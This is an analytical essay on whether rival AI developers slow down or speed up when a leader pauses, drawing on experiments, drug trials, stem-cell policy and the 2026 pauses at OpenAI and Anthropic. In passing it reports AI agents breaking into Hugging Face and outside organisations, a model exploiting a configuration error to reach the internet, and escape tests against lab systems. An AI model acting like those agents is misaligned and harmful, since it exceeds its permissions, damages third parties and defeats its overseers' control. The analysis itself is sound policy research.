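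Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot seems to have slowed down. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an older model, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Moonshot has tried to rent more compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. When the two companies lost access to American models and chips, they looked for replacements, as a firm in a waiting game does when it can no longer count on copying the winner.

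This is imperfect evidence about a slowdown. The reports rest on anonymous sources, and the defences and the chip rule took effect within months of each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation mainly affect the later refinement of models, and so take effect sooner, while limits on compute affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. The companies also lost access while American developers were still racing. A slowdown would also leave the companies less to copy, but it would reduce the pressure on them to keep up.

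A shortage of chips limits what China can gain from extra effort. By the formula above, doubling Chinese compute would gain about three and a quarter months, or less if copying already makes up part of the difference. A person who knows Moonshot's operations said that computing capacity inside China couldn't replace what the company rents abroad. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese chips, such as Huawei's, can sustain long training runs at the level of leading Western developers. China's response to an American slowdown could therefore be weak for a year and much stronger later.

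Some Chinese developers want to depend less on American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports two explanations, that he wanted to avoid angering the White House and that he thinks copying Claude can help a company narrow the gap but will hardly ever let it take the lead. If other developers follow him, they may progress more slowly at first, but an American slowdown would then hold them back less.

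Chinese companies also learn from American progress what is worth attempting. A source told the same newsletter that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too, so they put effort into repeating it. With fewer American breakthroughs, Chinese companies might have less reason to invest and so reduce their effort.

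Beijing may also slow its companies for its own reasons. In 2023, Chinese companies held up new models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. China accepted that delay while it was behind. Its later tests have mostly concerned political and social content. A Chinese model that could hack as well as Mythos might alarm officials similarly, but so far Xi Jinping has strongly backed open-source AI, most recently in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026.

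## How rivals responded in experiments, drug development and stem-cell research

The reactions of Z.ai and Moonshot are only indirect evidence of what a rival does when the leader slows down. More direct evidence comes from other races, including experiments with paid volunteers, drug development after a competitor drops a project, and stem-cell research after the United States restricted funding for it. None of these races could end in a disaster for everyone, which limits what they can show about AI.

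### A race between two volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

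In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

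The rules imply the following expected earnings in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Choices over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the other never does | 109 for the first, 9 for the other | 103 and 9 | 99 and 9 |

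At the two higher risks, the players do much better if both stay Safe, but a player who chooses Unsafe even once wins the race if the other never does. At the 10 percent risk there is hardly a dilemma, because the pair does no worse by racing.

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 players. They had predicted that players would be more careful with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent maximum, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. Players in the 10 percent group did so 64 percent of the time, but that group is harder to compare with the others because the researchers added it after seeing the earlier results, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

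Choosing Safe is a mild unilateral slowdown that cuts a player's speed by a third for one round. The evidence on how opponents responded comes from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han turned to after their predictions failed. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as if they had chosen Safe. Since players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time on average, this implies a rate of roughly 67 percent after an opponent's Unsafe choice and 46 percent after a Safe one. On this evidence, the players' speeds were strategic complements.

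The estimated size of the effect depends on the method. For players who had just chosen Safe, the multiplier is 1.9 in one regression. In another, which allows each pair its own general rate of Unsafe choices, it is 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the apparent matching may therefore arise because some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others throughout.

The experiment also favoured matching, because each player saw the other's choice as soon as the round ended and could respond minutes later. The habit of reciprocating, which people also show in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, is the main thing that could carry over to AI. It may be weaker in a company with investors and a board, and no player in this experiment could test it by halting completely.

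### Whether players who fell behind took more risks

The paper's title refers to another exploratory result, that players chose Unsafe more often when behind and less often when ahead. This is the less secure of the two findings. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression omits the player's first choice of the game. After a player's own Unsafe choice, a larger lead is instead associated with more Unsafe choices. A simpler regression that doesn't separate these cases also links being ahead with slightly more Unsafe choices.

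The effect, if it is real, could come from the game's rules rather than a fear of falling behind. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose earns more from choosing Unsafe in every round and takes no risk. But in the AI race, a disaster caused by a follower's own system would hurt the follower whether or not it was winning.

Economists had run patent races in the laboratory before the AI race experiment. Daniel Zizzo's 2002 experiment was a repeated race with uncertain progress, the setting Harris and Vickers analysed in 1987. In their model, efforts rise as the gap closes, so a follower that is catching up should work harder when the leader pauses. The AI race experiment can't test this prediction, because Unsafe is both the fast choice and the risky one. A player who is behind and chooses Unsafe may be working harder to catch up, as in Doraszelski's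 model, or gambling, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. In the experiments on other contests that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people took more risks when they had little chance of winning, which fits the gambling explanation better.

The experiment also can't show discouragement, such as when a follower in a patent race might give up because research costs money. Players in the experiment pay nothing to keep racing, so even one with no hope of winning has no reason to stop.

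### When a competitor drops a drug

Drug companies race for much larger prizes, and disclosure rules usually let them learn quickly when a competitor stops. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed about 10,600 projects between 1997 and 2014. Each project was a drug in phase II trials for one disease. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He compared how often companies ended a project in the six months after a competitor's failure with how often they ended projects of the same age, for the same disease, without such news.

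A competitor's exit gives a company a reason to continue, because it leaves more of the market to those who remain, and a reason to stop, because it may be a sign that the line of research doesn't work. Krieger separates these effects by comparing different kinds of competitor. When a drug that treats the same disease through a different biological mechanism fails, the company faces less competition but learns little about its own drug. The failure of a drug that uses the same mechanism against a different disease gives the company information about its own drug without reducing the competition it faces.

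| Competitor's failed project | What its end changes for the company | Change in the company's rate of ending its own project |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, different mechanism | Less competition | About zero |
| Different disease, same mechanism | News about the mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, same mechanism | Both | +109% |

The news had the larger effect. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing that failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

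Two companies that use the same mechanism might also fail at about the same time because the mechanism is bad, without learning from each other. To check this, Krieger looked only at projects too young to have finished their own trials and found effects of similar size. Exit rates also didn't rise before the competitor's announcement.

The absolute effects are smaller than the percentages suggest. Companies ended about 1.2 percent of projects in an average quarter, so a 109 percent increase raises the rate to about 2.5 percent. Most companies therefore carried on even after their closest competitor failed. By Krieger's rough estimate, companies would have kept projects in phase II only 3.7 percent longer in total if they had learned nothing from competitors' failures.

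The first row of the table applies to a pause that carries no news. The average effect is about zero, but when few other companies were working on the same disease, a competitor's exit made a company less likely to drop its own project. Frontier AI also has few competitors, so this is some evidence that a pause without news would make a rival less likely to quit. It doesn't show that the rival would work harder, because Krieger measures whether companies ended projects, not how much they spent on the ones they kept.

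### When a safety pause is bad news

A simplified version of Krieger's model shows how the two effects combine. The company continues a project as long as pV is larger than c, where p is the project's chance of success, V is the value of success and c is the remaining cost. If p is 0.3, V is 100 and c is 25, continuing is worth 5. If a competitor leaves and V rises to 120, continuing is worth 11. But if the exit also lowers the company's estimate of p to 0.2, pV is only 24, and the company stops.

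Whether a safety pause resembles the last case depends on why the leader paused. A laboratory might stop because it has found that a training method produces models that hide what they are doing. If it publishes the evidence, rivals that use the same method learn something about their own research. The pause makes the finding more believable, because few companies would give up progress over a danger they had invented.

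If a pause follows from a new law, a public pledge or general caution, rivals learn nothing new about their own models, only that they have less competition.

A leader might also pause because its new model is too capable, for instance at breaking into computer systems. Announcing this would help a rival that wants the same capability by showing that the research works, as o1 did for reasoning models. The leader could reduce but not eliminate this help by saying as little as possible about how it built the model.

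Rivals may also misread a pause. If they suspect the leader has run into a technical obstacle, they may cut their own research for a reason unrelated to safety, but they have no reason to cut it if they think the leader has run out of money.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race towards disaster, news of danger can make a rival stop earlier. In the earlier example, the rival kept going after the other side stopped in year 6. It would have stopped too if it had seen evidence that the yearly risk had already reached 10 percent, which equalled its profit gain.

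However, bad news would probably deter AI developers less than it deters drug companies. A company can't sell a drug that harms patients or fails to help them, so a failed trial lowers its expected earnings from a similar drug. An AI model with a dangerous flaw might sell very well until something went wrong, and much of the harm might then fall on other people. The developer would have more reason to stop if it feared harm to itself or expected regulators to step in.

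Who pauses also matters. Krieger found that companies in phase III, the last stage before approval, didn't react when a competitor failed in phase II, presumably because they already had better evidence of their own. By analogy, a follower should learn more from a leader's pause than the leader would from a follower's. A pause may also influence rivals only briefly, since companies reacted to their closest competitors' failures almost entirely in the first six months.

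### Whether research budgets move together

A more direct question is whether a company spends less on research when its competitor does. Comparing their budgets can't settle this, because both may rise when a discovery makes the whole field more promising. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) avoids this problem by using changes in US federal and state tax incentives for research. When a company cuts research because of a tax change, the cut has nothing to do with how promising the technology is, so it is about as close to a unilateral slowdown as ordinary business data come.

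Like Krieger, they distinguish companies that share a technology from companies that sell competing products. An early draft, *Identifying technological spillovers and product market rivalry* (2004), sets out three outcomes to examine: a company's market value, its patents and its own research spending. Useful knowledge from another company's research should raise a company's market value and increase its patents, while research that helps a competitor win customers should lower its market value. Theory alone can't predict whether the company's own research spending will rise or fall.

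Bloom and colleagues find that the gains from shared knowledge outweigh the losses to competitors. The total return to research, before subtracting its cost, is at least twice the return to the company that pays for it. So when a company cuts its research, everyone else combined loses at least as much as the company does.

This supports the view that rivals would lose something from a pause, but it doesn't show that they would cut their own research, because a rival could lose from the pause and still do best by researching as much as before. The average also includes companies that share a technology but sell different products, and these can benefit from each other's research without competing for customers. AI laboratories use similar technology and sell similar products. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, when one of two such competitors cuts its research, the other does the same only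 if more than half of the benefit of each one's research spills over to the other.

How much rivals lose from a pause also depends on who pauses and what research they stop. Bloom and colleagues find that smaller companies' research benefits others less because these companies tend to work in technological niches. Rivals should therefore lose more when the pause is by a laboratory whose methods the whole industry uses than when it is by a specialist. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) finds that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later. If AI is similar, rivals would lose more from a pause in exploratory research than from a pause in refining existing models. But AI laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so rivals may learn less from either kind of research even without a pause.

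### The American limits on stem-cell research

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any cell in the body. Researchers obtain them by destroying embryos, and Bush limited the funding to cell lines that already existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* puts the number of lines at 21. The United States was an early leader in the field, since James Thomson's group in Wisconsin had been the first to isolate the cells, in 1998. The policy was therefore a unilateral slowdown by a leading country, adopted for ethical reasons.

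The policy was a mild slowdown. Researchers could still use private and state money for any cell line, although those with federal grants had to keep separate laboratories for federally funded work and other work. The policy also released the first federal money for this research. It was restrictive compared with what scientists had expected, because the previous administration had invited applications on more generous terms.

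Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimate what would have happened without the policy by comparing research on human embryonic stem cells with research on RNA interference, a method for switching off genes. Both fields had an American breakthrough in 1998 and spread abroad at similar rates, but no government restricted RNA interference. The researchers count how often later papers cited 16 founding articles on stem cells, separating citations by authors in the United States from those by authors elsewhere, and do the same for RNA interference. If American stem-cell research falls behind the rest of the world and American research on RNA interference doesn't, the policy is the likely cause.

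By this measure, American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 percent short of the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. American output recovered between 2004 and 2007, even though President Obama didn't lift the restriction until 2009.

The recovery came mainly from leading universities and from Americans working with partners abroad. Harvard, for example, raised money from private donors. State programmes probably did little to start the recovery, because no state paid for research projects until December 2005. Scientists in the field mostly disagreed with the policy, and those with money or foreign contacts found ways around it.

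### What other countries gained

The estimate by Furman and colleagues compares the United States with the rest of the world, so other countries did gain ground on the United States for a few years. It is harder to say whether they did more research than they would have anyway. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their commitment to the field, hoping for an advantage. China, South Korea and Singapore later made significant contributions, but their spending on science was growing in general. Few countries changed their policies radically when the United States did, and Furman and colleagues say their data can't identify the effect on any single country abroad.

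The American restriction doesn't seem to have led other countries to hold back. Austria, Ireland and Italy didn't allow scientists to derive new cell lines or work on existing ones, and Germany allowed work only on existing ones, but nothing in the study links these rules to it. Countries with permissive rules generally continued their research, and some expanded it. Americans also helped with some of the work abroad, because collaborating with foreign laboratories was one way around the limits.

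An opinion article in The Scientist, *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, argues that the policy increased funding worldwide because it mobilised state governments, industry and philanthropists. Funding may have risen, but the early drop in American output suggests that the new money came too late or was too small to prevent a loss. The United States doesn't seem to have suffered much in the longer run. According to the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research*, most of the world's stem-cell scientists and companies are there, although this covers stem cells of every kind.

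For AI, the stem-cell case is most useful as a warning about partial restrictions. Frontier laboratories run on private money, so conditions on federal grants would hardly affect them. A legal limit on training would be harder to avoid at home, but researchers might still move abroad or work with foreign partners. That would be harder for them than it was for stem-cell scientists, because a frontier model needs far more equipment than a cell culture, and the United States controls access to many of the chips.

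The temporary setback could also matter more in AI, where leads are short. If a leader seven months ahead became 37 percent slower, roughly the American shortfall in stem-cell research, a follower that kept its old pace without copying would catch up in about 19 months, well before a three-year slump ended. In Gan's six-month example, where the follower depends heavily on copying, the leader could slow down by that much and stay ahead.

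## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own research without an agreement that bound their rivals. These pauses come closer to a direct test of how rivals respond than the evidence from drug trials or stem cell research does.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The three-step race supports that condition, since only a leader that is far ahead loses little by standing still in it.

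### What stopped and for how long

OpenAI's first pause followed a security failure in July, when AI agents in one of its tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and it comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI disclosed the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experimental runs were held longer. Other small-scale training continued, as did work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI launched its new flagship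 model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had similarly paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems.

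That month OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). This product decision doesn't show that research slowed.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was the company's second pause, and no accident prompted it. Amodei says the purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued and will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*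 (2026).

| Pause | What stopped | Length | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July hack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but until August 28 for the largest run | August 18 |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | August 31 |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | By September 25 |
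| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | October 26 |

The disclosure dates matter because a rival can't respond to a pause it hasn't heard about. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended. Rivals heard about the September pause by the 25th, but OpenAI didn't announce that training had resumed until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on these two announcements would have thought OpenAI was paused for four weeks, when its training was stopped for only six days of that time.

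Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test because its share prospectus mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on October 26, before or near the start of the delay. But outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

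### Smaller changes that last longer

Some of the safeguards may slow research for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the model activity it covers. If that applied to all of OpenAI's research, the same chips would do about 17 percent less of it. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, research would then be 9 percent slower, a delay of about a month every year. The actual delay is probably well below that because the monitoring covers only part of the research, but it recurs, whereas the first pause was a one-time delay of two weeks.

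Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on more capable successors, though safety work is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The progress lost depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it makes research 10 percent faster than the old model did, waiting 14 days loses about one day of progress and waiting 90 days loses about eight. If it makes research 50 percent faster, the losses are about five days and 30 days.

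Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A rival that expects Anthropic to drop them has little reason to change its own plans.

### What rivals said and signed

Rival executives responded quickly to the calls for a slowdown, and most approved. On September 11, news broke that OpenAI's Sam Altman had told staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A day later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities. Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

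Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match this. The promise does not limit how much research OpenAI does, but it could matter for later pauses because such evaluators could confirm to rivals that a pause is real, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised audits and safety controls in four layers, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still make research safer. If every laboratory in his model had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe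 in a race would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. If the laboratories also had a common rule on research, it would fall to 4 percent.

Gan's model may understate how much audits can slow development. OpenAI stopped training twice because its security fell short of its own standards. If an auditor found similar faults elsewhere, that might lead to more pauses, even though the accord doesn't mention speed.

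OpenAI's later statements also concern common rules. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a ceiling for capability until they can monitor their models better. On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A company can sincerely want a limit that binds everyone and still race until there is one, as the laboratories in Gan's model do.

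Amodei thinks that rivals copy each other's safety practices, through what he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires people who chose it for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff. However, it applies to safety practices that a company can adopt without doing less capability research.

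Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. If so, a leader that fell back might reduce the pressure on its rivals to pursue either.

### What rivals released

The companies' releases don't suggest a slowdown. Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on August 12, according to 9to5Mac, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Chinese developers also kept releasing models, and where they fell behind schedule, the reported causes were chip limits and defences against distillation. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that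 the industry didn't need to slow down together.

Release dates are poor evidence of research effort, however. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Training and testing a frontier model takes longer than two days, so the release can't have been a response. A developer may also hold a model back for months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos from February to June. If Google changed its training plans in November because of Anthropic's delay, the effect probably wouldn't appear in its products until well into 2027.

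Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying the release of Mythos, according to Tech Trenches. Research presumably continued during the four-month delay, so the lead may have shrunk mainly in the models that customers could buy rather than in research.

### Pauses with a common cause

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back reinforcement learning at around the same time in the summer, but both had had similar accidents, so each had a reason to stop even if the other had carried on. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The timing also counts against the idea that Anthropic was matching OpenAI's pause. Anthropic's pause had lasted several weeks by August 31, and the two announcements were less than two weeks apart, so it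 must have begun before OpenAI announced its own.

A company can also learn from a rival's accident. The drug companies Krieger studied dropped projects when they learned something about their own drug from a competitor's failure, and AI developers may have learned from the attack on Hugging Face in the same way. Any developer that trains agents with similar tools could see that its own agents might do the same, so it would have had reason to check its systems even if OpenAI had never paused.

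Anthropic's November delay followed no incident, which rules out the most obvious cause it could share with a rival's delay, but other shared causes remain. Amodei says he changed his mind about pace partly because AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, and people at other laboratories could see that too. Staff at several companies were also worried. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter asking for more coordination on pace. If another developer delays a training run in 2027, it may be reacting to these pressures rather than to Anthropic's delay.

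### How much response the models predict

Even if a rival did respond to one of these pauses, outsiders would probably not notice the response. The patent race with running costs, described earlier, is the version most favourable to matching. In that model, with a discount rate of 5 percent, a rival that learns of a six-week halt cuts its research spending by about 3 percent at the start and restores it by the end of the halt. For an 11-day halt, the cut is about 1 percent. If a laboratory's stock of chips doubles every six months, it grows by 3 percent in about eight days, so ordinary growth would quickly hide the response.

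Gan's three-laboratory baseline predicts that rivals won't respond to a very small cut. In that model, finishing six weeks late lowers a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 31 percent. Even counting the loss from waiting, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.04. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The sacrifice is modest in Gan's model, though he chose the strength of the contest to fit an assumed level of racing.

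The three-step race gives Amodei's view more support. A follower that can move at twice the leader's pace can catch up if the pause lasts at least half the raw lead. A six-week pause is therefore long enough to close a lead of up to three months, which is about the gap he describes. A follower would have good reason to sprint in that case if it had spare chips. OpenAI seems to have had few spare chips in September, when demand for Astra strained its computing capacity.

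Google's steady releases don't settle which model is right, because in *Racing to Ruin* a rival keeps going if the stop comes too early or if it can't see the stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that the company doesn't know what safety standards its rivals apply. Developers would need to see much more of each other's work than that for a rival to match a pause quickly.

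The pauses contradict the simplest model of the race, in which no company ever slows down alone. Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for a rival to do the same. Its leaders may think the risk to the company justifies the delay, or they may care about harm to everyone else, which most of the economic models leave out.

### Customers, staff and investors

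If the pauses drove resources to rivals, OpenAI or Anthropic should have lost some, but customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. In September, two weeks after restarting its largest run, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it lacked the chips to serve them. Some of the people it turned away may have gone to competitors, but because of that shortage rather than the pause.

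Investors had a clearer chance to object, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The company then listed on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest share offering in history. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them at that day's close, so the rise may have had little to do with Amodei's essay. Nobody knows whether investors would have paid more if Anthropic hadn't paused.

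Most of the staff movement was within Anthropic, where dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work by the end of November and over 100 more were to follow. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference among the teams giving up people, so the moves could slow capability research after the training run begins. Caution may also help with recruitment. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and Siddiqui mentions resignations at OpenAI among the events behind OpenAI's more cautious stance. However, a company that slows down may lose some researchers who want to build the most capable models.

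OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". That is believable, since 11 days without reinforcement learning is lost time in a close race. But the delay could be all that OpenAI lost, with no customer or researcher moving to a rival.

### What would show a response

Finding out how a rival responds would require its internal data from before and after it learned of the pause. Three kinds would help most, and the economic models predict different patterns in them.

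| Data from the rival | If it eases off | If it works harder | If it only has less to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for research | Falls | Rises | Unchanged |
| Planned training starts | Move later | Move earlier | Unchanged |
| Capability of internal models | Improves more slowly | Improves faster, unless it relied heavily on copying | Improves more slowly |

A rival's capabilities could grow more slowly because it has eased off or because it has less to copy, and the compute figures are needed to tell which. They would have to list research separately from serving customers, because a company's total compute can grow while the compute it uses for research shrinks. The training dates would have to come from plans recorded before the pause, since a company could otherwise describe any ordinary delay as restraint. Embedded evaluators could collect all of this without publishing it,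 and Anthropic has begun working with some.

OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity over time as a measure of internal progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which.

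Companies can't easily compare these scores because each uses different data, but each company's own trend on a fixed sample would be enough to detect a response. The larger problem is that training after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining score. A perplexity chart could therefore show Anthropic's delay in pretraining, but it would probably have missed both of OpenAI's pauses, which stopped reinforcement learning.
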